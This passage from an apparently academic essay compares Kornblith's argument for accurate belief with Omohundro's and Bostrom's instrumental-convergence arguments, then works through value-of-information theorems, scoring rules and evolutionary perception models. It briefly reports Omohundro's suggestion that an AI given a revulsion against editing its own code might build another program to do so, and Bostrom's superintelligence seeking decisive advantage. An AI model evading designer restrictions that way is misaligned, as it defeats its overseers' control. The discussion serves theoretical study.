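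One point in Omohundro's favour is that an agent can lose in the same way without a bookmaker. Suppose an umbrella is worth £1 to the person with the credences of 0.6 if tomorrow is wet, a sun hat is worth £1 to her if it is dry, and each costs 55p. She buys both and loses 10p, just as she did with the tickets. But she will meet such cases less often than she would with a bookmaker, who looks for prices that will trap her. And the chess robot could have incoherent credences about medieval shipping for ever without losing a game because of them. Omohundro says only that a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Given that condition, he and Bostrom differ mainly about how often the repair is worth the resources, and Bostrom's caution seems right for beliefs that the agent rarely or never acts on.

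Bostrom's next limit concerns useless knowledge. If an agent doesn't value understanding for its own sake, there is no general reason to expect it to seek cognitive enhancement that won't help it. Which abilities are useful depends on its final goals and its situation. An agent with access to reliable expert advice, for example, may be indifferent to having intelligence and knowledge of its own.

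The point about advice limits how much an agent needs to know, but it doesn't challenge the accuracy premise. A patient who understands nothing about her illness can do very well by following a good doctor. She relies on the doctor having accurate beliefs, and she needs some of her own, for example that this doctor is competent and that the label says two tablets and not twenty. But she doesn't need general knowledge of medicine. This limit matters more to Kornblith, who wants to conclude that a person's whole cognitive system should be accurate, than to Bostrom, who claims only that many agents will want more intelligence and information.

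Another limit is that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, and an agent may prefer to have less of it if this burden outweighs the benefits. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, a marine animal whose larva digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. He also mentions agents that want to be ignorant of something, and agents that do better when others can see that they lack certain knowledge. He says that all these considerations often apply to humans, and that much of the information in the world is irrelevant to our goals.

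Bostrom makes a much stronger claim about an agent that has goals it could always advance further and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. "At least in this special case", he writes, a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. His qualifications matter less there, since an agent that stands to shape the whole future could gain enough to justify a great deal of research that turns out to be useless. He doesn't say that ordinary agents in ordinary circumstances would value it nearly as highly.

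Later writers on instrumental convergence may describe this subgoal as having an accurate world model, which is an agent's internal representation of how things are and what its actions would cause. Bostrom's own terms are cognitive enhancement, skill at prediction and many kinds of information. Omohundro comes closer, since he writes of a rational agent's model of the world and expects such models to become more accurate, but he doesn't list an accurate model among the drives. The later description is fair if it keeps Bostrom's limits, since an agent may want an accurate model of only the part of the world it has to deal with.

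### The two arguments side by side

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom presents his argument as a version of Kornblith's, and philosophers who write about either side don't seem to have connected the two. Hannon and a co-author, for example, cite Kornblith's 1993 paper among works that explain the force of epistemic norms by their usefulness, but they are writing about human belief. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation. It uses the names already given to Kornblith's premises and adds one more, the *predictive step*, for the move from "this would serve the system's goal" to "the system will pursue it".

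| | Kornblith | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goals | Everyone who values anything | Almost every sufficiently powerful system that seeks goals | Agents with any of a wide range of final goals |
| Guidance premise | People choose by their beliefs about their options, the consequences and their own values | A system takes the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals | Intelligent agents predict, plan and reason from ends to means |
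| Accuracy premise | Choices serve our desires better when we evaluate the options accurately | Information and better sensors help a system to reach its goal | Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve decisions |
| Generality step | From one purchase to any desire, and to the whole cognitive system | From chess to almost any goal, within the limits of cost | To a wide range of goals and situations, and to many kinds of information |
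| Final step | Normative: everyone has a reason to judge ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to truth | Predictive: the tendencies will appear unless something counteracts them | Predictive: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals |

The guidance premise is almost the same in all three. In the published version of his paper, Omohundro (2008) has an AI choose the actions it *believes* are most likely to meet its goals, while the definition in his talk mentions only the actions most likely to succeed. The difference matters because a system can pick actions that are likely to succeed without having any beliefs, as the system that always moves left does. The accuracy premise can't apply to a system without beliefs, and Kornblith's argument has the same limit.

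Both arguments depend most on the accuracy premise. If accurate beliefs didn't generally improve choices, Kornblith's shopper would have no reason to care about reliability, and better sensors wouldn't help the chess robot. Bostrom states the premise as a tendency, while Kornblith says we need accurate beliefs whatever we care about. Sharadin, writing about Bostrom, points out that an argument of this kind needs an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. Bostrom's definition implies that promoting a goal means raising the chance of achieving it. Kornblith gives no definition, but he too has to say in what sense accurate beliefs serve a desire, particularly when they happen to lead to a worse result. Harry's true belief about his departure time served him badly, although people who believe timetables usually do better than people who don't.

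The arguments differ most clearly in the generality step, though later writers sometimes blur the difference. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which criticizes the picture of an AI with a single overriding goal, describes the convergence thesis as covering goals that help an agent achieve "any" goal. Bostrom's definition requires only that they help with a wide range of goals, although he introduces it with a looser sentence about almost any final goal.

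*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a formal reading of the weaker claim, on which a convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful for most final goals. To make "most" precise without knowing which goals an agent has, the paper draws utility functions at random. The draw is symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a free choice among three others. If no two outcomes are tied, each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the second door is best with probability 3/4. On this reading the second door is the convergent choice, even though one agent in four would do better with the first.

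Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions like these, and Omohundro sets aside agents that want to be wrong about the world as "perverse" and irrelevant to practical technology. Kornblith cannot set exceptions aside, because his norm has to apply to everyone, including the miser and the monk. If unreliable ways of forming beliefs served someone's desires better, Kornblith's argument would give that person no reason to care about truth.

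Kornblith's argument also requires more of an agent's thinking to be accurate than Bostrom's does. Bostrom can say that an agent will seek the information it needs and neglect the rest, whereas Kornblith holds the whole cognitive system to the standard of truth because it serves all our concerns. An agent that could edit itself in detail might not have to meet that standard. It could keep a very accurate model of chess and inaccurate views on medieval shipping, as long as the errors didn't spread. People have much less control over which of their habits of thought carry over from one subject to another, so Kornblith's inference is perhaps stronger for human beings than for machines.

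In the final step, Omohundro and Bostrom make a prediction, which facts about behavior could more easily contradict than Kornblith's claim about reasons. A woman who knows that wishful thinking is costing her money, and continues anyway, is not a counterexample to Kornblith, because on his account she has a reason to stop and is ignoring it. An advanced AI system that made no effort to improve its beliefs, when better ones would serve its goal and take few resources to acquire, would count against Omohundro unless something had counteracted the tendency. Many such systems would also count against Bostrom. Omohundro doubts that designers could easily suppress these tendencies. He suggests that a system given a revulsion against editing its own code might build another program to do the work for it.

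## Why accurate beliefs lead to better choices

Kornblith's shopper buys a bad toaster because she believes whatever pleases her, and Omohundro's chess robot wins more games with better information. Both cases make the accuracy premise plausible, but neither shows how much accurate beliefs help, or whether they ever fail to help. Decision theorists have an exact answer to the narrower question of whether a person does better to choose now or to learn something first. Their answer, the value-of-information theorem, takes a few lines to prove and leads to the broader point about accuracy.

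### Free evidence

The theorem became well known as the solution to a puzzle about probability that the British philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. Ayer imagined someone deciding whether to bet on a horse named Eclipse. She knows that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other things that bear on the race. Surely she should bet based on everything she knows. But some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, the horse's probability of winning given only the fact about the jockey is just as correct as its probability given everything she knows, and it is unclear why she should prefer the second.

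The statistician I. J. Good replied with a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's proof and shows that several people had reached the result before him. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved it in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had also proved it, in a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found among his papers in 1986. A journal published the note as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

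Suppose a person must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several possible states of the world is actual. Before choosing, she can ask a question with a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The theorem assumes that asking doesn't make any outcome worse for her, doesn't change the state of the world, and gets her the true answer. It also assumes that she *conditionalizes*, meaning that her new credence in each state is her earlier credence in that state given that answer, and that she always takes an act with the highest expected utility. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of choosing after she hears the answer is at least as high as that of choosing now.

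To prove it, write P(s) for her credence in state s, P(e) for her credence that the answer will be e, and U(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Her present credence in a state is the average of the credences she would have after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The expected utility of any act therefore splits up in the same way:

Σ P(s) × U(a, s) = Σ P(e) × (expected utility of a, given e)

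Let a* be the act she would choose now. The two plans then compare as follows:

Choosing now = Σ P(e) × (expected utility of a*, given e)

Choosing after = Σ P(e) × (highest expected utility of any act, given e)

For each answer, the highest expected utility is at least that of a*, because a* is one of the available acts. So the second sum is at least as large as the first, and it is larger if she thinks some possible answer would make another act better than a*. If she asks first, she can still choose a*, and she may find a reason to choose something better.

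The theorem is about acquiring new evidence, but Ayer's bettor already has hers. Good's answer was to treat what she already knows as a record, and to treat consulting that record as making another observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, she should consult all of it.

### A toaster and a test

Toaster A is worth 6 to a shopper. Toaster B is worth 10 to her if it works and 0 if it is faulty, and half the toasters of B's make are faulty. If she chooses now, B's expected value is 5, so she buys A.

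A free, infallible test would let her buy B when it is sound and A when it isn't. She would get 10 half the time and 6 half the time, an average of 8, so the test is worth 2 to her. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth less. If B passes, her credence that it is sound rises to 0.8, which makes B worth 8, and she buys it. If B fails, her credence drops to 0.2 and she buys A. Her expected value is 7, so the test is worth 1. With a test that is right 60% of the time, a pass raises B's expected value only to 6, which is no better than A.

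| Test | Credence that B is sound if it passes | Credence that B is sound if it fails | Expected value of choosing after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 80% reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 | 1 |
| 60% reliable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

The 60% test provides some information about B, but it is worthless to her because no result would give her a reason to change her choice.

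Ramsey's proof explains this pattern. He showed that if you plot how much a person can expect to gain against her credence in an unknown claim, the curve bends upwards. The shopper buys A at any credence up to 0.6 that B is sound, so her curve is flat at 6 until that point and then rises in a straight line to 10. A test moves her credence up or down from 0.5, and the possible movements average to zero. Because the curve bends upwards, the average height at the two new credences can't be lower than the height at 0.5. The 80% test moves her to 0.8 or 0.2, where the heights are 8 and 6. The 60% test moves her to 0.6 or 0.4, where both heights are 6.

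A shopper who gets no test but believes an advertisement might have a credence of 0.9 that B is sound, so she values B at 9 and buys it. Since half of these toasters are faulty, this gets her 5 on average, when she could have had 6 by buying A. A shopper with a credence of 0.1 makes an equally large error about B but loses nothing, because she buys A.

### Expected gains and actual losses

The 80% test makes one shopper in ten worse off. In 40% of cases, B is sound and passes, so the shopper gets 10 instead of 6. In 10% of cases, B is faulty but passes, so she gets 0 instead of 6. In the other half, B fails and she buys A, as she would have done without the test. Averaged over all cases, the gains are 1.6 and the losses 0.6, which leaves the net gain of 1 in the table.

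Even evidence that rules out only false possibilities can lead to a worse outcome. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example. You know that the weather is sunny, windy or rainy, and you think the three equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so you would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go out, and it turns out to be windy. You get 6, but would have got 8 if you had learned nothing. Asking whether it was raining was still a good plan, because it raised your expected value from 8 to about 9.3. You had a two-thirds chance of going out, for an average of 10, and a one-third chance of staying in for 8.

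The accuracy premise has to be a claim about what accurate beliefs can be expected to do, because a true belief can sometimes leave its holder worse off. Harry, for example, had a true belief about his flight's departure time, which enabled him to catch a plane that crashed. He was unlucky, since nothing he knew distinguished that flight from any other.

The expected gain in the theorem is based on the person's own credences before she learns anything, and those may be wrong. Suppose the shopper thinks the test is 80% reliable when it is no better than tossing a coin. She will take the test. Half the time B will pass and she will buy it, getting 5 on average, and the rest of the time she will buy A. Her overall average is 5.5, which is worse than the 6 she would get by buying A without a test. The theorem still holds, because she did expect to gain by her own credences.

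Hosiasson's paper addresses this gap. She noted that a card drawn from an ordinary pack has a 3/13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. Someone who notices a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, will put the chance at 1/5. A ticket that costs 22p and pays £1 if the card is one of these looks worth buying to someone who hasn't seen the mark, but it loses 2p on average. According to Torsell, Hosiasson gave two arguments for preferring the better-informed figure, both about a person who bets repeatedly. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and concluded that the bettor will in fact win at least as much with more evidence as with less. In the second, she dropped this assumption and concluded only that the bettor can expect to win at least as much, by the bettor's own probabilities.

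Kornblith and the AI theorists need to show that evidence improves actual results, since a shopper who wants better toast isn't satisfied by merely expecting it. This requires an assumption like Hosiasson's about frequencies, and Omohundro makes one about a system's starting probabilities. In practice, evidence reliably helps people who are already roughly right about how far to trust their sources.

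### From evidence to accuracy

The theorem is about learning, whereas the accuracy premise is about how good one's beliefs are, however one came by them. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) connects the two using a theorem that the statistician M. J. Schervish published in 1989. Suppose you have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. You may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, whether to drive or walk, or whether to bet on the weather, and you don't yet know which. You can still work out how much you would lose by acting on that credence in each decision, and average the losses.

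Suppose tickets that pay £1 if it rains are on sale at prices from nothing to £1, with all prices equally likely. Someone with a credence of x that it will rain buys any ticket that costs less than £x. If it rains, she has missed the tickets that cost more than £x, and her average loss over all the prices, compared with someone who knew the weather in advance, is (1 − x)²/2 pounds. If it stays dry, she has wasted money on the cheaper tickets, and her average loss is x²/2 pounds. Both losses are half the squared difference between her credence and the truth, so a credence of 0.7 costs her an average of 4.5p if it rains and 24.5p if it doesn't.

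The same arithmetic shows how much bad calibration costs. If the real chance of rain is q, someone with a credence of x loses (x − q)²/2 more on average than someone whose credence is q. On mornings with a 70% chance of rain, a credence of 0.8 costs an extra half-penny per ticket. A credence of 0.2 is five times as far off and costs an extra 12.5p, twenty-five times as much.

Scores that arise in this way are *proper*, meaning that a person always expects her own credence to score at least as well as any other. She chooses whatever is best by her own credences, so she can't expect another credence to lead her to better choices. Some natural measures of accuracy are not proper, such as the plain distance between a credence and the truth, without squaring. Levinstein applies this measure to an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball, from which someone will draw at random. A person with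 a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 4/3 in total. A person with a credence of 0 in each is off by only 1, although she is sure that no colour will come up. Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake need proper scores for their arguments, but have found it hard to explain why other measures are illegitimate. Levinstein's explanation is that, under some natural assumptions, averaging practical losses gives exactly the kind of score they accept.

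Which proper score a person should use depends on the decisions she expects to face. The squared score suits someone whose decision thresholds are spread evenly across all levels of credence. If she only ever had to choose between toasters A and B, only whether her credence that B is sound was above or below 0.6 would matter, and a credence nearer the real chance could lead to a worse choice. For example, if B's real chance of being sound is 0.5, a credence of 0.61 is nearer to it than 0.3 is, but it would lead her to buy B when A is the better choice. When two credences err in the same direction, the nearer one never leads to a worse choice on average, but when they err in opposite directions, its advantage holds only on average over a wide enough range of decisions.

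Levinstein makes the accuracy premise more exact. When people choose by their credences, and the credences have no effects except through those choices, credences closer to the real chances lead to smaller average losses over a broad range of decisions. This doesn't cover false beliefs that help people in other ways. Levinstein assumes for the sake of argument that accuracy is valuable only for its practical results, which is also Kornblith's starting point. Levinstein's result supports Kornblith's claim that we should insulate our standards for belief from our particular concerns, because a person who doesn't yet know what she will use a credence for has a reason to judge it by its accuracy.

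Pettigrew reports Graham Oddie's 1997 proof that gathering free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences and very often raises it. Pettigrew also shows that Good's theorem still holds for someone who doesn't know which decision she will face, as long as she treats the decision as evidence once it arises. For example, if dealers mostly discount faulty goods, a shopper who is offered B at half price should treat the offer as evidence that B is faulty.

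### Agents who would refuse free evidence

The proof assumes that the value of an act now is the average of its values after each possible answer, which is true if people maximise expected utility. Savage defended a related idea, the *sure-thing principle*, with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result.

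Maurice Allais challenged this principle in 1953 with a lottery of 100 tickets. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble in which 89 tickets pay £1 million, ten pay £5 million and one pays nothing. But many of the same people prefer a gamble in which ten tickets pay £5 million to one in which eleven pay £1 million, with the other tickets paying nothing. In each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both options. Suppose a person with both preferences can find out, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of those 89. If it isn't, in either pair she must choose between a certain £1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. Either choice goes against her original preference in one of the pairs, and when facing that pair she would rather not find out.

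Some philosophers think such preferences are reasonable and have built decision theories that allow for them, such as Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. In this theory, a person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight is smaller than the chance. Suppose the shopper's weight is the square of the chance, and she can have the 80% test for free. If B passes, she will value it at 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 and buy it. But before the test, the plan to buy B if it passes and A otherwise gives her a 0.9 chance of at least 6 and a 0.4 chance of 10. She values this plan at 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = 5.5, which is less than the certain 6 she gets from toaster A, so she refuses the test.

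She would accept an infallible test, which she values at 6 + 0.5² × 4 = 7. She rejects the fallible test only because a faulty toaster might pass it. This fits the general result in Buchak (2010), *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, that refusing evidence is practically rational if the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

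Imprecise credences cause a similar failure. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person who won't settle on one credence for black might give it the range from 0 to 2/3. One rule she could follow is to compare options by their lowest expected value across that range. Suppose she must choose between two bets that each pay £1 million if she wins. She wins the first if the ball is black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly 2/3, and the second if it is red or yellow, which could have a chance as low as 1/3. Under this rule, she prefers the first bet.

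Now suppose someone offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black could be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so she will bet on red or yellow. Before she is told anything, that bet's chance of winning could be as low as 1/3, while the other bet's chance is exactly 2/3. Accepting the information would mean giving up the bet she prefers, so she would pay not to be told.

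These cases limit what an argument from usefulness can prove. People who think that rationality allows this kind of caution must also accept that it sometimes allows avoiding free evidence. This is a problem for Kornblith, whose norm has to apply to people whatever their attitude to risk. It is less of a problem for Omohundro, who expects advanced systems to modify themselves until they maximise expected utility. But neither the shopper nor the bettor at the urn wants to be wrong. The shopper's reason for refusing the test depends on accurate beliefs about how reliable it is and how she would react to a pass. If she could commit to buying A whatever the result, the test would do her no harm.

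The theorem can also fail because of the kind of evidence available. Pettigrew imagines a man with a handkerchief in his pocket that you know to be rose, teal or ochre, each equally likely. If it is rose or teal, he will tell you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he will tell you "teal or ochre". You can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Its expected value is now −1/3, so you decline. After either answer, if you just rule out the colour he didn't name, your credence in teal will be 1/2 and you will accept the gamble. So asking makes you worse off, even though everything he tells you is true. The theorem requires that exactly one of the possible answers be true, but here both are true if the handkerchief is teal. You could avoid the loss if you knew how he chose his words, because he mentions ochre only when the handkerchief is ochre.

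Good's conclusion can still hold under other departures from his assumptions. For example, a glimpse of a gauge in poor light may make someone more confident of a reading without making her certain of anything. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free evidence of this kind also never lowers expected utility, provided people update on it by a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed.

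### What accuracy costs

Most evidence isn't free, and the simplest way to allow for this is to subtract its cost from the expected payoff. Suppose the infallible toaster test costs 3. The shopper can expect 8 − 3 = 5 if she takes it and 6 if she buys A straight away, so she should skip it, even though it would give her a perfectly accurate belief about B. She should pay at most 2 for the infallible test, at most 1 for the 80% test, and nothing for the 60% test.

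The answer changes if she can use the information more than once. Suppose she is buying ten toasters for a hotel, and the test shows whether B's design is sound, so that either all ten will work or none will. Without the test she would buy ten of A, for a total of 60. With it she can expect 80 − 3 = 77. Learning a fact usually takes the same money or effort however often one will use it, while the benefit grows with each use. That is why the chess robot can gain so much by rewriting its search routine, and why Bostrom expects a would-be first superintelligence to value cognitive enhancement so highly.

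Gathering evidence also takes time that a person could spend on something else. In Pettigrew's example, looking at the sky might mean losing the chance to make a sandwich. Hosiasson proved that if two sources require the same resources, and one would tell you everything the other would and more, you can't expect to do worse by choosing the more informative one. For example, knowing the temperature in both Baltimore and Boston is at least as good as knowing it in Baltimore alone.

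Thinking also takes time and can go wrong, but Good's theorem assumes that a person works out her new credences and the best act instantly and without error. Even checking that one's beliefs are consistent can be impossibly slow. A hundred independent yes-or-no claims can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Kornblith, who wanted cognitive systems to be fast as well as accurate, referred readers on this point to Christopher Cherniak's book *Minimal Rationality* (1986).

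Psychologists and computer scientists use *resource-rational* models to study thinking under limits of time and memory. These models treat each further step of reasoning like the toaster test. The step is worth taking if the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the time and memory it uses. In these models, the best strategy is often a shortcut that quickly gives a roughly right answer.

Small errors often cost little, as the rain tickets show. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of rain from a record of similar mornings. With 25 mornings, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.1, which costs her half a penny per ticket. With 100 mornings, the typical error halves and the cost falls to an eighth of a penny. The 75 extra mornings therefore save her less than 0.4p per ticket, which isn't worth the trouble of looking them up for one ticket but adds up to over £3,000 for a million.

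Beliefs also take up space, and brains need energy. Bostrom notes that, on the standard measure, information has no value to you if you know it will never affect your decisions. This explains his example of the sea squirt, which has few choices left for a brain to improve once it has stopped moving for good.

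## Whether accuracy is useful for every goal

An accurate belief about toaster B helped the shopper because she was about to choose between A and B. The generality step extends this conclusion from cases like hers to any goal. Kornblith's version also extends it from the beliefs that enter into a choice to the whole mind that produces them. Whether the step succeeds depends on which of several claims is meant.

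### Three readings of the generality step

"Accurate beliefs are useful for every goal" could mean any of these:

- *Local usefulness*: for every goal, some true beliefs help an agent to achieve it.
- *Common usefulness*: some true beliefs help with every goal.
- *General reliability*: for every goal, an agent does better with a mind that is reliable on all subjects than with any other kind of mind.

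Local usefulness means that for every goal g, some true belief b serves it (∀g ∃b), while common usefulness means that some true belief b serves every goal g (∃b ∀g). The first does not imply the second, just as "everyone has a mother" does not imply "someone is everyone's mother", but the two are easy to confuse.

Local usefulness nearly follows from the guidance and accuracy premises. If an agent chooses by its beliefs, and accurate beliefs lead to better choices, then accurate beliefs about the things its choices depend on make it better off, whatever it wants. The exceptions are agents whose best choice doesn't depend on anything they could get wrong, such as Omohundro's system that always moves left, which needs no beliefs.

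Even if every goal is served by some true beliefs, it doesn't follow that the same beliefs serve different goals. The facts that help a baker might have been entirely different from those that help a sailor. In practice they overlap, since both need to know how long they can work without sleep and how far they can trust their own memories. Bostrom relies on this kind of overlap when he predicts that agents will value many kinds of information, though he needs it only for a wide range of goals rather than every goal.

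Kornblith concludes that our cognitive systems as a whole should be accurate, but that doesn't follow from the two premises either. Someone might have accurate beliefs about everything she ever acts on and absurd beliefs about everything else, and the accuracy premise would give her no reason to change.

### Counting blades of grass

In *The Value of True Belief*, Berker considers someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard. She needs many true beliefs, such as beliefs about where the Yard ends and which patches she has already covered. But Berker can't see how it would help her to have a true belief about the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Adding either the hypothesis or its denial to the standard axioms of set theory lets us prove nothing new about finite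 numbers, so she could be wrong about it without miscounting as a result.

Berker concludes that Kornblith has shown at most that some true beliefs are useful to anyone with a goal, when he needs to show that every true belief is. Kornblith's conclusion doesn't require that much, because he recommends truth-conducive ways of forming beliefs, and these can be worth having even if many of the beliefs they produce are useless. Good eyesight is useful although most of what a person sees doesn't matter to her. McGrath is sure Kornblith would agree that we need true beliefs about matters relevant to our desires, and not only about pure mathematics. But a narrower objection remains. If someone whose goal is to count blades of grass could be careful about grass and careless about set theory, her goal would give her no reason to be careful about both.

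Berker suggests that Kornblith might reply with an idea from the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, that all beliefs are interconnected, however trivial or isolated they seem. McGrath also sees a resemblance to Clifford in the point that a vast number of beliefs feed into any one choice. The reply works for many beliefs that look irrelevant. The grass counter may need to know something about mowers, moss and the university's gardening budget. But an error does harm only if it affects a choice, and errors often don't get that far. If each belief in a chain has a one in five chance of passing an error on to the next, a chain of four links passes on fewer than two errors in a thousand. No such chain connects the continuum hypothesis to the counter's choices. Interconnection therefore makes more true beliefs useful, but not all of them.

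Another reply is that nobody knows what she will need to know later. Levinstein's result supports this, since a person who can't foresee her decisions has a reason to judge credences by their accuracy. This reply defends reliable methods much better than it defends particular beliefs. Suppose a method will give someone 10,000 beliefs, each with a one in a thousand chance of mattering, and she loses 5 units of value for each false belief that matters. About ten of the beliefs will matter, and she can't tell which. If a fifth of her beliefs are false, checking any single one gains her only 0.001 units on average. But lowering the method's error rate from 20% to 10% gains her 5 units on average. So uncertainty about the future can justify reliability on subjects that have some chance of becoming relevant, but the counter can be practically sure that set theory will never be relevant.

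A third possibility is that the counter can't be careful about grass and careless about set theory, because she uses the same memory and reasoning for both. If she believes whatever pleases her about infinite sets, she may acquire a habit that spoils her counting. McGrath compares this with a problem about moral rules. People may be unable to follow the rule "always do whatever has the best results", even though it seems unbeatable if rules are judged by the results of following them. Similarly, "form accurate beliefs exactly when they are useful" looks better than "form accurate beliefs", but people may be unable to adopt it. To follow it, the counter would need accurate beliefs about when accuracy is useful.

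McGrath says that only evidence can settle which ways of forming beliefs are available to us. In ordinary experience, poor eyesight or a poor memory affects a person's beliefs on every subject, but a meticulous accountant can be credulous about horoscopes without this affecting the accounts. The case for general reliability therefore looks strongest for basic faculties and weaker for habits of thought that people can confine to one subject. It also depends on facts about human psychology, which makes it less useful to Kornblith, who wanted a norm that applies to anyone with a desire.

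### What natural selection rewards

Evolution offers a way to examine the last reply, since natural selection shaped animals' faculties according to their usefulness. Vision researchers often claim that it favours accurate perception. The psychologist Donald Hoffman has argued against them, partly using *interface games*, evolutionary games in which different ways of perceiving compete. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) introduced these games. Under the standard equations, called replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark) also discusses genetic algorithms, which evolve strategies in a computer by copying, varying and selecting them, and reports that strategies tuned to fitness can drive accurate perception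 to extinction.

In a simplified example, an animal has to choose between two pools whose salt levels are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Water between 25 and 75 is good for it, and any other water is useless. The animal can perceive each pool in only one of two ways. One type of animal sees whether the salt level is below or above 50. This perception is coarse but accurate, yet it doesn't help the animal choose, because half the low pools and half the high ones are good. That animal drinks good water half the time. Another type sees good pools as green and all others as red. It drinks good water whenever at least one of the two pools is good, which is three-quarters of the time. If offspring are proportional to good drinks, the ratio of the second type to the first rises by half in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the second type makes up 98% of the population after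 ten generations.

The winning animal can't tell which of two pools is saltier, and it sees the freshest and the saltiest water as the same. But its labels are perfectly accurate about whether water is good for it, which is all it has to decide. The example therefore counts against general reliability but not against the accuracy premise. An animal that perceived the exact salt level could also choose well three-quarters of the time, so it would lose the competition only if perceiving the extra detail had some disadvantage.

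Hoffman and others later proved the "fitness-beats-truth" theorem, which is more general and easier to misread. It compares two strategies for acting on an uncertain perception. The "truth" strategy picks the most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. The "fitness" strategy averages the payoffs over all the possible states. Suppose brown berries are nutritious 60% of the time, with a payoff of 5, and poisonous 40% of the time, with a payoff of −10. Green berries always have a payoff of 2. The truth strategy takes brown berries to be nutritious and eats them, for an average payoff of −1, while the fitness strategy eats the green ones and gets 2.

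But an agent with accurate credences who maximises expected utility would also choose the green berries. The truth strategy does worse because it ignores uncertainty, and Kornblith allowed from the start that accurate probabilities could stand in for true beliefs. Natural selection might give an animal a preference for green berries without giving it any credences, but that preference serves the animal well only because brown berries are poisonous that often.

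The salt example changes when the animal acquires a second need. Suppose it sometimes has to find water for its young, who can drink anything below 50. The green and red labels don't help with this, since half the pools under each label are below 50, but the low and high labels do. If the two needs arise equally often, neither pair of labels is better than the other. With both pairs, the animal succeeds three-quarters of the time whichever need it has. It also knows which quarter of the scale each pool falls in, so two sets of labels, each tuned to one need, together give a fairly accurate reading of the salt level. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues reported evolutionary simulations that link accurate perception to flexible goals in much the same way.

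The cognitive scientist Edelman accepts Hoffman's point that percepts need not resemble their objects, but argues that perception can be truthful about relations and expects evolutionary pressure to favour this. The animal with both sets of labels may not know what salt is, or may experience saltiness as a colour, but it can still tell which of two pools is saltier whenever they fall in different quarters of the scale.

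### World models and the range of goals

AI researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a capable agent must have an accurate picture of its surroundings. An early attempt, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, is reputed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, as it is for Omohundro's system that always moves left.

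Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more informative result in *General agents contain world models*. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of instructions, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

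The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and a robot must press it ten times. The robot's first move, made before any presses, commits it to either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings". An optimal robot will choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, over "at most 6". But it will choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance, over "more than 7". Someone who sees only that the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" between r = 6 and r = 7 can infer that the lever's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range is only about 0.01 wide. An observer can work out the whole set of probabilities from similar bets about every action in every state.

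For a probability p, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

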